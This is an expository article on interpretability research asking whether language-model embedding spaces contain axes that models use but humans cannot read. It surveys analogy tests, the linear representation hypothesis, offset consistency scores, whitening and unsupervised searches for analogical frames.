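# Axes in language-model embedding spaces that models use and people cannot read

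## What an axis in an embedding space is, and the question asked about it

A language model is a program that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It first converts each word into a list of numbers. These numbers are the word's coordinates in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, called the embedding space. Some directions in that space match ideas people have. For example, one leads from singular nouns to their plurals, and another leads from words for men to the corresponding words for women. Researchers found these directions by starting with an idea and looking for a direction that matched it. It is still a largely open question whether models also rely on directions that fit no human description.

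### From tokens to vectors and back

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, has about 32,000 of them. The embedding matrix is a table with one row per token, and each row is the vector the model starts from when it processes that token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each row holds 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, along with everything else in the model, to improve its predictions.

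The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the vector at every position in the light of the text before it. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. The word "bank" has a single row in the embedding matrix, but its hidden states differ between a sentence that opens with rivers and one that opens with loans. At the top of the stack a second table, the unembedding matrix, supplies another vector for every token. To score a candidate next token, the model takes the dot product of that token's unembedding vector with the final hidden state (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

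P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

Here λ(x) is the final hidden state after the text x, γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. The notation comes from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which calls λ(x) an "embedding". This can be confusing, because λ(x) is not a row of the embedding matrix.

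### Difference vectors and the cosine

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a difference vector, or offset. For example, woman − man is the arrow from "man" to "woman". The usual way to compare two offsets is by the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

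In an invented two-dimensional space, "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1.5, 3), "king" at (4, 1) and "queen" at (4, 4). Then woman − man is (0.5, 2) and queen − king is (0, 3). The cosine between them is 0.97, so they are nearly parallel, and it is natural to call their common direction gender. The four points nearly form a parallelogram, so the other pair of sides is also close to parallel. King − man is (3, 0) and queen − woman is (2.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.93, and their common direction is something like royalty.

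The example comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They took the input table of a recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time, and found roughly constant offsets in it. For example, apple − apples was close to car − cars, although the network was given no explicit information about grammar. They then wrote 8,000 questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", computed b − a + c, and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. With 1,600-dimensional vectors, this method was right 39.6% of the time. Guessing would be right a small fraction of one percent of the time, so the regularity is real. The method did far better on verbs (62%) than on nouns (29%).

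Later results were just as uneven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogy questions but below 30% on a larger one. The parallelogram is a tendency whose strength depends heavily on the word pairs tested.

Park and colleagues turned the tendency into a definition. A concept such as male⇒female has a direction in the unembedding matrix if the difference vector of every word pair that varies only in that concept is a positive multiple of one fixed vector. So queen − king must point in the same direction as woman − man. Real pairs satisfy this only roughly, so Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 by averaging the differences of all pairs but one, projecting the remaining pair's difference onto that average, and comparing the result with those for 100,000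 random word pairs. The true pairs aligned with the direction substantially better than the random ones for every concept except thing⇒part.

The unembedding matrix is a convenient place to look because there the link from a difference vector to the model's behaviour is plain arithmetic. Divide the softmax formula for "queen" by the one for "king", take the logarithm, and the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

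log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The log-odds between two words are the dot product of the final hidden state with the difference between the two words' vectors. If many pairs share a direction, a single shift of the hidden state changes the odds in all of them. Park and colleagues tested this with the text "Long live the", for which Llama 2's most likely next word is "king". They computed a matching shift from the male⇒female direction and added it to the hidden state in increasing amounts. "Queen" soon became the most likely word, and at the largest amount "king" was no longer among the top five.

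A model's probabilities do not determine the cosines between its difference vectors. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final hidden state by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the dot products and therefore all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the angles between difference vectors. Exactly parallel differences remain parallel, while nearly parallel ones may end up with a quite different cosine. Park and colleagues choose a geometry, based on how the unembedding vectors spread, in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the problem is more general. The claim that word pairs share an offset does not depend on angles, but the usual evidence for it does, so anyone who reports a cosine has chosen a geometry, knowingly or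 not.

### Uno's question

All of this work starts from an idea and collects word pairs to fit it. In a February 2025 talk, Takeaki Uno, a computer scientist who works on data-mining algorithms, proposed starting from the vectors instead, finding groups of word pairs whose differences are similar, and then asking what the groups mean.

The only known record of the talk is a listener's rough notes, *Data Mining on LLM Vector Space*. They describe the problem of finding groups of pairs (u₁, v₁), …, (uₖ, vₖ) whose differences uᵢ − vᵢ all satisfy some condition, but the sentence breaks off before giving it. The condition is probably that the differences agree, since the stated aim is to find axis-like structures and the worked example is king − man = queen − woman. It is fairly clear that the search was meant to find out whether there are axes "useful for the machine but not human-understandable".

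The notes also express doubt that the king and queen equation holds in every model, because it depends on the training data. They include the question of whether king − man or man − king is more essential, and they describe putting a vector into words as a kind of rounding that loses some of the original meaning. Where to search is unclear, because the notes' term "context space" could mean either the hidden states or the embedding matrix.

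Starting from ideas and searching for matching directions has worked well, but it can only find directions for ideas people already have. People had named all 27 of the concepts tested in Llama 2 before the test began. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) criticize most tools for looking inside models for the same limitation. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, needs labelled examples. Contrastive methods need two sets of texts that differ in a property the researcher has chosen. Researchers usually judge even methods that need no labels by how many of the results people can name. Models may look full of familiar concepts partly because nobody has had a tool for finding unfamiliar ones. This also matters for safety, because people who monitor a model watch for categories they can specify, such as deception or harmful intent.

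That argument is a good reason to look for such axes, but it is not evidence that they exist. Pierucci and colleagues outline a research programme and do not report a discovery. Their most useful step is to distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a direction, measure it and intervene on it without being able to say what it represents.

### Four tests

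Uno's question combines several claims that can fail independently, and a candidate direction has to survive a test of each.

1. The pairs align. Their difference vectors point in nearly the same direction.
2. The alignment is not chance. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contains about 512 million pairs, and among that many arrows some groups will be close to parallel by luck. Only a direction along which pairs align more than chance allows counts as an axis.
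3. The model uses the direction. Removing or altering it changes the output more than the same treatment of matched control directions does.
4. People cannot read the direction. A direction is readable if it has a description that lets people predict where new words will fall on it.

A direction that passes all four tests is a machine-only axis. The gender direction in Llama 2 does well on the first three and fails the fourth, as it should.

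The test of use includes control directions because some effects follow from the architecture alone. By the log-odds formula above, the difference between any two unembedding vectors affects the model's choice between those two words, even if they are as unrelated as "teapot" and "Tuesday". Such an effect is not evidence that the model has organised anything along that direction.

Readability is awkward to test because an axis counts as unreadable only when attempts to describe it have failed. No one can try every description, so "unreadable" always means unreadable so far. Lee and colleagues recount a case that gives reason for caution. Researchers trained a small GPT on the moves of the board game Othello, then trained linear probes to tell from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white stone. The probes were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers instead probed for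 whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. The information had been there in a simple form all along, but the researchers had been describing it in the wrong terms.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Searching for axes makes sense only if models store information along directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do. "Linear" here means that a feature of the input corresponds to a direction. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version, in which networks have directions for some or many of the features they use, from a strong version, in which they have directions for all or the vast majority.

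Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. The weak form, by contrast, is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can reply to any counterexample that it was not one of the "some" features.

A machine-only axis requires only the weak form. The failure of the strong form still matters because a model could represent distinctions alien to people in shapes that a search for parallel differences would never detect. If such a search found nothing, that would be evidence against unreadable axes but not against other unreadable structures.

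Neither form implies that people can understand the directions. Smith treats that as a further assumption, which much research makes without stating it, and illustrates the point with a loop counter in a program. The counter is a single, well-defined variable with a clear job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and anyone studying it in isolation would struggle to work out its purpose. A network could use a direction for something similar. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith considered the most defensible version, though still doubtful, to be that directions are the model's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them. That version is compatible with what Uno was asking about.

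One reader of the essay objected that existing techniques cannot yet tell whether the strong form is false or whether it is true but the features are beyond human interpretation. In both cases, researchers fail to find readable directions. Smith answered that the two cases can be distinguished, because a structure that the model clearly uses and that does not break down into directions would count against the strong form, whether or not anyone could read it. This seems right, but it requires showing that the model uses a structure without first knowing what the structure means, so use and meaning need separate tests.

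There may also be a great many directions to sort through, because a model can store more features than the space has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* cites the classical result that if only k of m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store them, provided that the decoding method can be non-linear. The paper therefore distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to decode them linearly.

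Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question because the hypothesis has so many versions. A testable claim has to name a model, a layer or table in that model, a feature and a dataset. It must also state whether it concerns formation, meaning that one can recover the feature from the vectors, or use, meaning that the rest of the model acts on the feature.

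The definition requires a feature, but the feature doesn't need a name, so Uno's question can still be asked about an axis that nobody can describe. A feature can be any rule that assigns a value to each input, and Lee and colleagues allow the rule to be the output of another network. A list of word pairs can also serve as the rule. The list fixes a direction, which gives every other word a position, and one can test this on words outside the list before anyone has proposed a meaning.

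It is harder to avoid specifying where in the model an axis lies. The theory of Park and colleagues covers only the final hidden state and the unembedding matrix, while Lee and colleagues find that experiments tend to report the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that this mismatch has no settled explanation. If an axis is found in the embedding matrix, a further experiment is therefore needed to show whether it is also present in later layers.

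## Measuring whether word pairs form an axis

The first of the four tests is whether the difference vectors of a set of word pairs point the same way. Researchers have usually checked this with Mikolov and colleagues' analogy test, which is a poor measure of how parallel the differences are.

### What the analogy test measures

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, took the test's score apart. If one ignores the lengths of the vectors, the score of "queen" is a sum of three terms:

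(king + woman − man)·queen = king·queen + (woman − man)·(queen − king) + (woman − man)·king

The first term measures how similar "queen" is to "king". The second measures how well the two differences align, which is what the test is supposed to detect. The third is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not affect which word is chosen.

Fournier and colleagues computed these terms for word2vec, a set of word vectors from 2013, on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The similarity term was large, and the alignment term was almost always smaller. So "queen" can be the top answer mostly because it is close to "king", whatever woman − man contributes. The word closest to "king" is "king" itself, which the standard test hides by excluding the three question words from the possible answers. On inflections such as plurals and past tenses,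 word2vec scored 68.6% with that exclusion and 9.9% without it.

A low score isn't very informative either, because word pairs can share a real direction that is too weak to produce a high score. "Queen" ranks above "king" only if the alignment of the differences outweighs the distance between the two words. On BATS, the alignment was weak but positive for every relation. Fournier and colleagues proposed two scores that measure the differences directly, to judge whether the alignment was strong enough to be meaningful.

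The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the difference vectors of a set of N pairs. If oᵢ is the difference vector of pair i, scaled to length 1, then

OCS = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ·oⱼ

The OCS is 1 if all the differences are parallel and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Comparing each difference vector with the average of all of them inflates the result, because each vector is part of that average. The mean cosine with the average direction is √(1/N + OCS·(N − 1)/N), so 50 unrelated differences would still score about 0.14. This is why Park and colleagues left the tested pair out of their averages.

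### A gap between groups and a step between partners

A high OCS can come from two different arrangements of the words, which a toy example can distinguish. Suppose each country has the vector (0, eᵢ) and its capital has the vector (1, eᵢ). The first coordinate marks whether the word is a country or a capital. The eᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, one per country, and represent whatever a country and its capital have in common, as France and Paris do. Subtracting each country from its own capital gives (1, 0), so any two of these differences have a cosine of 1.

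Now pair the words wrongly, France with Beijing and Kenya with Lima. The differences are (1, e_China − e_France) and (1, e_Peru − e_Kenya). Their dot product is still 1, which comes entirely from the first coordinate, but each now has length √3, so the cosine is 1/3. (It falls to 0 if the pairs overlap, as France–Beijing and China–Lima do, because China's vector enters the two differences with opposite signs.)

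Next, we give each capital its own vector fᵢ, at right angles to all the e's and to the other f's. Paris becomes (1, f_France) and no longer has anything in common with France. The true differences are now (1, fᵢ − eᵢ), and the cosine between any two is 1/3, the same as for reshuffled pairs. The gap between countries and capitals is as wide as before, but the vectors no longer link each country to its capital. Adding the average difference to France gives a point equally far from every capital.

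"Axis" can mean either a gap between two groups of words or a regular step from each word to its own partner. A gap alone can produce a very high OCS. For example, if the first coordinate differs by 3 instead of 1, differences between unrelated words have a cosine of 9/11, or about 0.82.

The pairing consistency score (PCS) detects the regular step. Fournier and colleagues keep the first word of each pair and shuffle the second words so that none returns to its true partner. They then ask how well the cosines among the true differences, sim(O), can be told from the cosines among the reshuffled ones, sim(O′):

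PCS = average over 50 reshufflings of AUC(sim(O), sim(O′))

AUC ("area under the curve") is here the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true set is higher than a randomly chosen one from the reshuffled set, with ties counting half. The PCS is 1 for the toy space in which capitals share a vector with their countries, and 0.5, the chance level, for the one in which they don't.

Both scores need a list of pairs but not a name for what the pairs have in common, so they also work on a list that a search program produced. The distinction between a regular step and a gap matters for such a program too. A regular step among 50 pairs gives 50 parallel differences, whereas a gap between two groups of 50 words gives 2,500 moderately parallel ones, so gaps could easily make up most of the results.

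### Scores for real and shuffled pairs

BATS has four types of relation: inflectional (cat and cats), derivational (quick and quickly), encyclopedic (France and Paris) and lexicographic (synonyms and antonyms). Fournier and colleagues compared the true pairs with several artificial sets. They made one by reshuffling the partners within a relation, and another by pairing words from groups that don't belong together, such as singular nouns and past-tense verbs. The table gives averages, including those for the token vectors of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

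| Relation type | word2vec OCS, true pairs | word2vec OCS, reshuffled | word2vec OCS, mismatched groups | word2vec PCS | GPT-2 OCS | GPT-2 PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.175 | 0.851 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.679 | 0.270 | 0.732 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.223 | 0.559 | 0.071 | 0.513 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.539 | 0.011 | 0.508 |

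Every artificial set had a PCS of about 0.5, as expected. The OCS distinguished real pairs from artificial ones much less well. For encyclopedic relations, reshuffling the partners lowered the OCS only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of the alignment came from the gap between the groups. Replacing the first words with random ones raised it slightly, to 0.204.

When both words in every pair were random, the OCS was 0.000. The average would be near zero in any space, because a random pair is as likely to come up in one order as in the other. Fournier and colleagues take the score as confirmation that differences are unlikely to align by chance, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since small groups of pairs could still align by luck.

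In GPT-2's token vectors, the offsets between words related by form are fairly consistent, but the offsets between words related by meaning are barely more consistent than chance. A search of its embedding matrix for consistent offsets should therefore find mostly prefixes and suffixes. GPT-2 does better than word2vec on derivational relations. This may be partly because its tokenizer splits many longer words into pieces, so words with the same ending may share a token.

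Park and colleagues tested Llama 2 by comparing true pairs with random pairs from the whole vocabulary. A gap alone would be enough to pass this test. Even in the toy space without any pairing, true differences have a cosine of 1/3 with each other, while random ones average zero. Of the 27 concepts, 26 passed, which establishes at least a gap for each of those 26. Testing whether Llama 2 also has a regular step from each country to its own capital requires comparing the true pairs with reshuffled ones.

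### Why differences align at all

The clearest account of how these directions arise without anyone designing them concerns older word vectors, which researchers compute from counts of how often words occur near each other. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not royal. Their main assumption is that each attribute independently affects which words occur near each other. In the simplest version, two words that agree on attribute k occur together 1 + sₖ times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree occur together 1 − sₖ times as often. If sₖ is 0.5, agreement makes the words one and a half times as likely to occur together, and disagreement makes them half as likely.

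These factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Writing αᵢₖ for the value of attribute k in word i,

log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] = constant + Σₖ γₖ αᵢₖ αⱼₖ, where γₖ = ½ log[(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)]

Methods such as GloVe fit vectors whose dot products match the left-hand side. Apart from the constant, one solution gives word i the coordinates √γₖ·αᵢₖ. Changing attribute k from −1 to +1 then moves coordinate k by 2√γₖ and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. All pairs that differ only in that attribute therefore have the same difference vector, so any two of them form an exact parallelogram.

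Real text doesn't fit these assumptions, but the result holds even when much of the co-occurrence data is removed or altered. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words in a 12-attribute version of the model, which removes over 97% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to what remained. Analogies still worked very well. They also erased the counts for the pairs that make up a relation, such as king with queen and man with woman, and accuracy hardly fell, either in the model or on counts from Wikipedia. Most of the information that "queen" is feminine comes from its co-occurrence with thousands of other words. An axis can therefore form from pairs of words that never appear together in the text, even if nobody has ever thought of them as pairs.

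Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the account leaves out words with several meanings and attributes that apply only to some words. It also concerns co-occurrence counts rather than the training of a language model. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) addresses next-token prediction. It also assumes hidden binary variables, and gives two reasons for differences to align. One, similar to the argument above, is that if a variable shifts the log-odds between partner words by the same amount in every context, the differences must be parallel, at least within the part of the space that those contexts span.

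The other reason is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. When a context determines the value of a variable, the model has to push the probability of the wrong word in every pair towards zero. For each pair, this means separating two classes, and in a simplified version of the problem, gradient descent converges on the direction that separates them with the widest margin. That direction is the same for all the pairs, so their differences become parallel as training continues.

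### Whether an attribute needs a name

Korchinski and colleagues justify their attributes by citing psychology experiments in which people list the features of things, and they test their predictions on analogies that people wrote. In the equations, however, an attribute is only a column of plus and minus ones, so the derivation would still hold for an attribute that no one had ever noticed.

Jiang and colleagues effectively ran this experiment, though for a different purpose. They generated three to seven meaningless binary variables with random dependencies and probabilities, then trained simple models to predict complete combinations of values from partly hidden ones. In the unembedding vectors, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same variable was between 0.97 and 1.00, far higher than anything in BATS. Difference vectors for real concepts in Llama 2 were much less aligned.

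In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove the related result that, under certain conditions, a model's final hidden state is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the hidden concepts behind the text. They call these concepts "human-interpretable", but a concept that no person has could satisfy all the conditions, which concern properties such as whether the concepts are discrete, how varied the token vectors are and how nearly the text determines the concepts.

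These theories do not require an attribute to have a human name, so they allow for machine-only axes. They do not show that such axes exist, because they take the attributes as given. It is an empirical question whether the statistics of the training text, most of which people wrote, contain strong, roughly independent factors that people have no word for.

Such factors are also likely to be hard to find through word pairs. Languages have matched words for distinctions that speakers care about, such as "king" and "queen" or "cat" and "cats", but not for an attribute nobody has named. In the 12-attribute version with 15% of the words, each attribute keeps only about 46 of its 2,048 pairs, because a pair survives only if both words do. The attribute's direction still affects every word, but few pairs reveal it. If this is right, unnamed attributes would be more likely to appear as gaps between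 groups of words than as consistent differences between paired words.

How often the two words appear together in training matters too. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as country and capital in three models whose training text is public. For each relation they fitted an affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, to approximate how the model gets from the subject's hidden state to the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden state and measured how often the model's answer changed as intended. This success rate rose with the number of times subject and object appeared together in training, with a correlation of 0.82. On average, it passed 90% at about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. How early in training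 a relation reached the threshold made little difference.

An affine map is a looser structure than an axis because its matrix can rotate and stretch each subject's vector differently. A constant difference vector is the special case in which the matrix leaves every vector unchanged. Even the looser affine structure is sometimes missing for relations the model usually gets right. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits with the fitted map worked only 44% of the time. Those stars and constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

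Merullo and colleagues report a correlation, and how often two words appear together may largely reflect how much text there is about both things. Their result therefore need not conflict with the finding that erasing a relation's own pairs does little harm. Whether joint appearances or the amount of text matters, rare words are a poor place to look for unknown axes.

### Rescaling the space before measuring angles

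All the cosines so far depend on a choice of geometry. Park and colleagues call the one they chose for the unembedding matrix the causal inner product. It replaces the ordinary dot product of two directions u and v with

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the method to concepts in several languages, gives an equivalent recipe: multiply every unembedding vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), then use ordinary dot products. This is known as whitening, and it makes the spread equal in all directions.

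Whitening can greatly change the cosine between two differences. Suppose vectors spread ten times as far along the first coordinate as along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The differences (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a raw cosine of 0.98. After whitening, they are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

Park and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that concepts which can vary freely should be perpendicular. Language and gender can vary freely, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The derivation also assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept barely helps predict the other. Learning that the word is French, for example, hardly changes the odds that it is feminine. These conditions determine the inner product except for one scale per dimension. Park and colleagues set these scales to 1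 for convenience, because they have no principle for choosing them.

Whitening makes the cosine the same in every equivalent version of the model, which isn't true of the raw cosine. When a matrix A changes the unembedding vectors but not the model's probabilities, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the A's cancel in the formula for the whitened cosine.

Whether whitening reveals the structure of meaning is less clear. Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 concept directions in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions look sensible. For example, directions for verb forms overlap with each other, and the direction for capital letters overlaps with those for some language pairs, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns. But Yao and colleagues cite an objection that high dimension and whitening can make directions nearly perpendicular whether or not the model has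 learned anything about the concepts. The derivation also covers only the unembedding matrix and the final hidden state. Whitening can amplify noise, too, because it enlarges directions in which the vectors barely vary.

Choosing a geometry is harder when the search doesn't begin with human ideas. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, on an unembedding matrix. Without whitening, the directions had no apparent coherent meaning, and the paper treats this as evidence that whitening is needed. That is reasonable if the aim is to find readable directions. Someone looking for unreadable ones can't choose a geometry by how readable its results are, because that would rule out the candidates in advance. The incoherent directions may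 well be artefacts, but only testing whether the model uses them could show that.

### Searching in the raw space

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, selected the part of a vector that particular attention heads extract, whereas whitening treats all the information in the vector alike. Attention heads are model components that copy information from one position in a text to another. Earlier work had identified heads in Llama-2-7b that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. Each head has a matrix that determines what it extracts from a hidden state, and Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of the 80 heads that best copied meaning. They put each word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", took its hidden state, multiplied it by the summed matrix and did the usual arithmetic, for example Athens − Greece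 + China.

The nearest word was the right one 47% of the time on raw hidden states and 80% of the time after the transformation. The heads that copy tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Summing all the heads' matrices worked less well on most tasks, so the gain depended on choosing the right heads. Accuracy also held up when Feucht and colleagues reduced the matrices to their 256 strongest directions out of 4,096.

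These percentages come from a nearest-word test that has some of the faults of earlier ones. The test chose answers only from the words in the task, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary. But it apparently allowed the question words as answers, which makes it harder, since the wrong answers were often question words. Comparing the PCS before and after the transformation would show more directly whether the transformation made the differences parallel or only brought the words in each pair closer together.

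Still, the result suggests that a search of raw hidden states could miss real axes. The differences of many word pairs could be identical in the part of the space that some heads read, while each difference also has an unrelated remainder r times as long as the shared part. The cosine between two raw differences would then be 1/(1 + r²), or 0.2 when r = 2.

The raw hidden states of more recent models show a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate word analogies and tested how well parallelism between word-vector differences predicted the ratings. Parallelism had a standardized effect of 0.193 in GloVe, compared with 0.033 to 0.094 in the hidden states of four open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. The models completed analogies very well, so the relations were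 presumably available to them in a form that raw cosines captured poorly.

The method of Feucht and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to unknown axes, because it uses heads chosen for copying meanings and spellings, which people recognize. A search without that bias could check every head for parallel differences in what it extracts. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 heads, so this would be feasible, but it would give pairs about a thousand times as many chances to align by luck.

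## Searching a vocabulary for axes without seed words

The OCS and the PCS can score a list of word pairs but cannot produce one. Uno suggested having a program produce the list. Given the vectors of n words, the program would return every large set of word pairs whose difference vectors are nearly parallel. Researchers have worked on versions of this problem, mostly with older word vectors and usually with some human hint to narrow the search.

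### The cost of comparing everything

A vocabulary of n words has n(n − 1)/2 difference vectors, counting a pair and its reverse once. For 100,000 words that is about 5 billion, which is a lot to store but feasible. Comparing them with each other takes far more computation. De Vine, Geva and Bruza (2018), in *Unsupervised Mining of Analogical Frames by Constraint Satisfaction*, put the number of four-word combinations at 100,000⁴, or 10²⁰. That count includes each parallelogram eight times, because one can start at any of its four corners and go round in either direction. Removing the duplicates still leaves about 10¹⁹.

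Searching for analogies takes less work when the features are yes-or-no values. Lepage (2014), in *Analogies Between Binary Images*, looked for analogies between Chinese characters, using yes-or-no features that a program computed from images of them. Suppose four characters have the features a = (0, 0, 1), b = (1, 0, 1), c = (0, 1, 0) and d = (1, 1, 0). Then b − a and d − c are both exactly (1, 0, 0). A program can compute the difference for each pair once and group the pairs by that difference, without comparing them with each other. For n characters, the work grows with n² instead of n⁴.

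De Vine and colleagues remark that it isn't obvious how to extend this to word vectors, whose coordinates are real numbers. Two differences between learned vectors are practically never equal, so each would end up in its own group. Rounding the coordinates doesn't help much. If two similar differences have a 99% chance of rounding to the same value on any one coordinate, they agree on all 300 coordinates of a typical older word vector about 5% of the time, and essentially never on all 4,096 coordinates of a Llama 2 token vector.

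Near-parallelism, unlike equality, also doesn't sort pairs into clear groups. One difference can lie 30 degrees from a second, and the second 30 degrees from a third, while the first and third are 60 degrees apart. Whether all three belong to one axis depends on the threshold and on where the program starts. "Every large set" therefore has no single right answer for real vectors, and each method below resolves this ambiguity differently.

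### Frames of six words

De Vine and colleagues came closest to a search without hints, using no example relations, dictionary or seed words. The vectors they searched included the public fastText vectors, which Facebook's researchers trained on 600 billion words and punctuation marks from the web.

Their program first lists each word's 15 to 30 nearest neighbours, depending on the setting. To save time, it finds candidates with a compressed binary code for each word, then re-ranks them with the full vectors. Two words can be partners only if each is on the other's list. Starting from any word, the program picks two of its neighbours as adjacent corners, then looks for a fourth word that neighbours both. Restricting partners this way makes the search feasible, because 50,000 words with lists of 30 give at most 50,000 × 30³ (1.35 billion) combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

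Each candidate then has to pass two tests. First, opposite sides must be roughly parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.3 in the looser setting and 0.5 in the stricter one. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the looser setting admits sides that are far from parallel. The second test is mutual prediction, which requires each of the four words to be the best answer to the analogy formed by the other three. Checking this against the whole vocabulary would be slow, so the program compares each word only with the ten nearest neighbours of each of three words in the analogy. De Vine and colleagues found that this comparison already eliminates most wrong answers.

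Four words turned out not to be enough. The program kept accepting sets like "oldest is to old as earliest is to earlier", where the last word should be "early". De Vine and colleagues could not find settings that removed such mistakes without also removing many good analogies. They therefore required six words in two rows of three, which they call an analogical frame. One of the frames they print is:

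| | | |
|---|---|---|
| eyes | eye | blindness |
| ears | ear | deafness |

The three differences from the top row to the bottom row must be parallel, and so must the corresponding differences along the two rows. A frame has only two more words than a single parallelogram, but it contains three parallelograms, which nearly triples the number of conditions. The program can extend a frame with more columns or rows, recalculating the average offsets as it adds them.

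With lists of 30 neighbours and the looser threshold, the search found 21,571 frames in 45.9 seconds on eight processor threads. De Vine and colleagues checked a random 1,000 of these by hand and found errors in nine.

A frame is much smaller than an axis. It has three parallel differences in one direction and two in the other, whereas the relations in BATS have 50 pairs each. Thousands of frames may share the plural direction, and De Vine and colleagues do not report how many distinct directions their frames contain. Finding axes would also require pooling frames with parallel offsets. Lengthening the neighbour lists from 15 to 30 words raised the number of frames from 13,282 to 21,571, and the count was still rising at the end, so the search had not found every frame.

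### Why almost every frame made sense

A program with no knowledge of human categories collected thousands of regularities, and people could make sense of nearly all the ones they checked. The error rate was 0.9%, which seems to be evidence against axes that only machines can read. Many of the regularities were grammatical or involved very common names. Others were synonyms, antonyms and parallels between subjects, such as "aircraft, flew, skies, air" matched with "ships, sailed, seas, naval".

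Word vectors may contain little else, but the design of the search would have produced much the same result even if they contained more.

The neighbour lists restrict the search most. With 50,000 words and lists of 30, at most 750,000 of the 1.25 billion pairs qualify, so the search excludes the other 99.94%. Neighbours in these vectors are words that people already find related, so a frame built from them will nearly always seem meaningful. The first step would exclude an axis that connected words with no obvious relation, however parallel its differences were.

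Mutual prediction also favours familiar relations. It amounts to running the analogy test four times, and a word can pass that test mainly by being close to the words in the question. It also requires a unique partner for each word, which inflections have but words in two contrasting groups generally don't. De Vine and colleagues say their frames are poorly suited to one-to-many relations.

They also tightened the conditions until the output consisted of valid analogies, judging validity by eye. They counted "oldest, old, earliest, earlier" as a mistake because a person could see what the fourth word should have been. Four words with parallel differences but no apparent meaning would also have counted as a mistake, and as a reason to tighten the conditions further, so the low error rate is partly circular.

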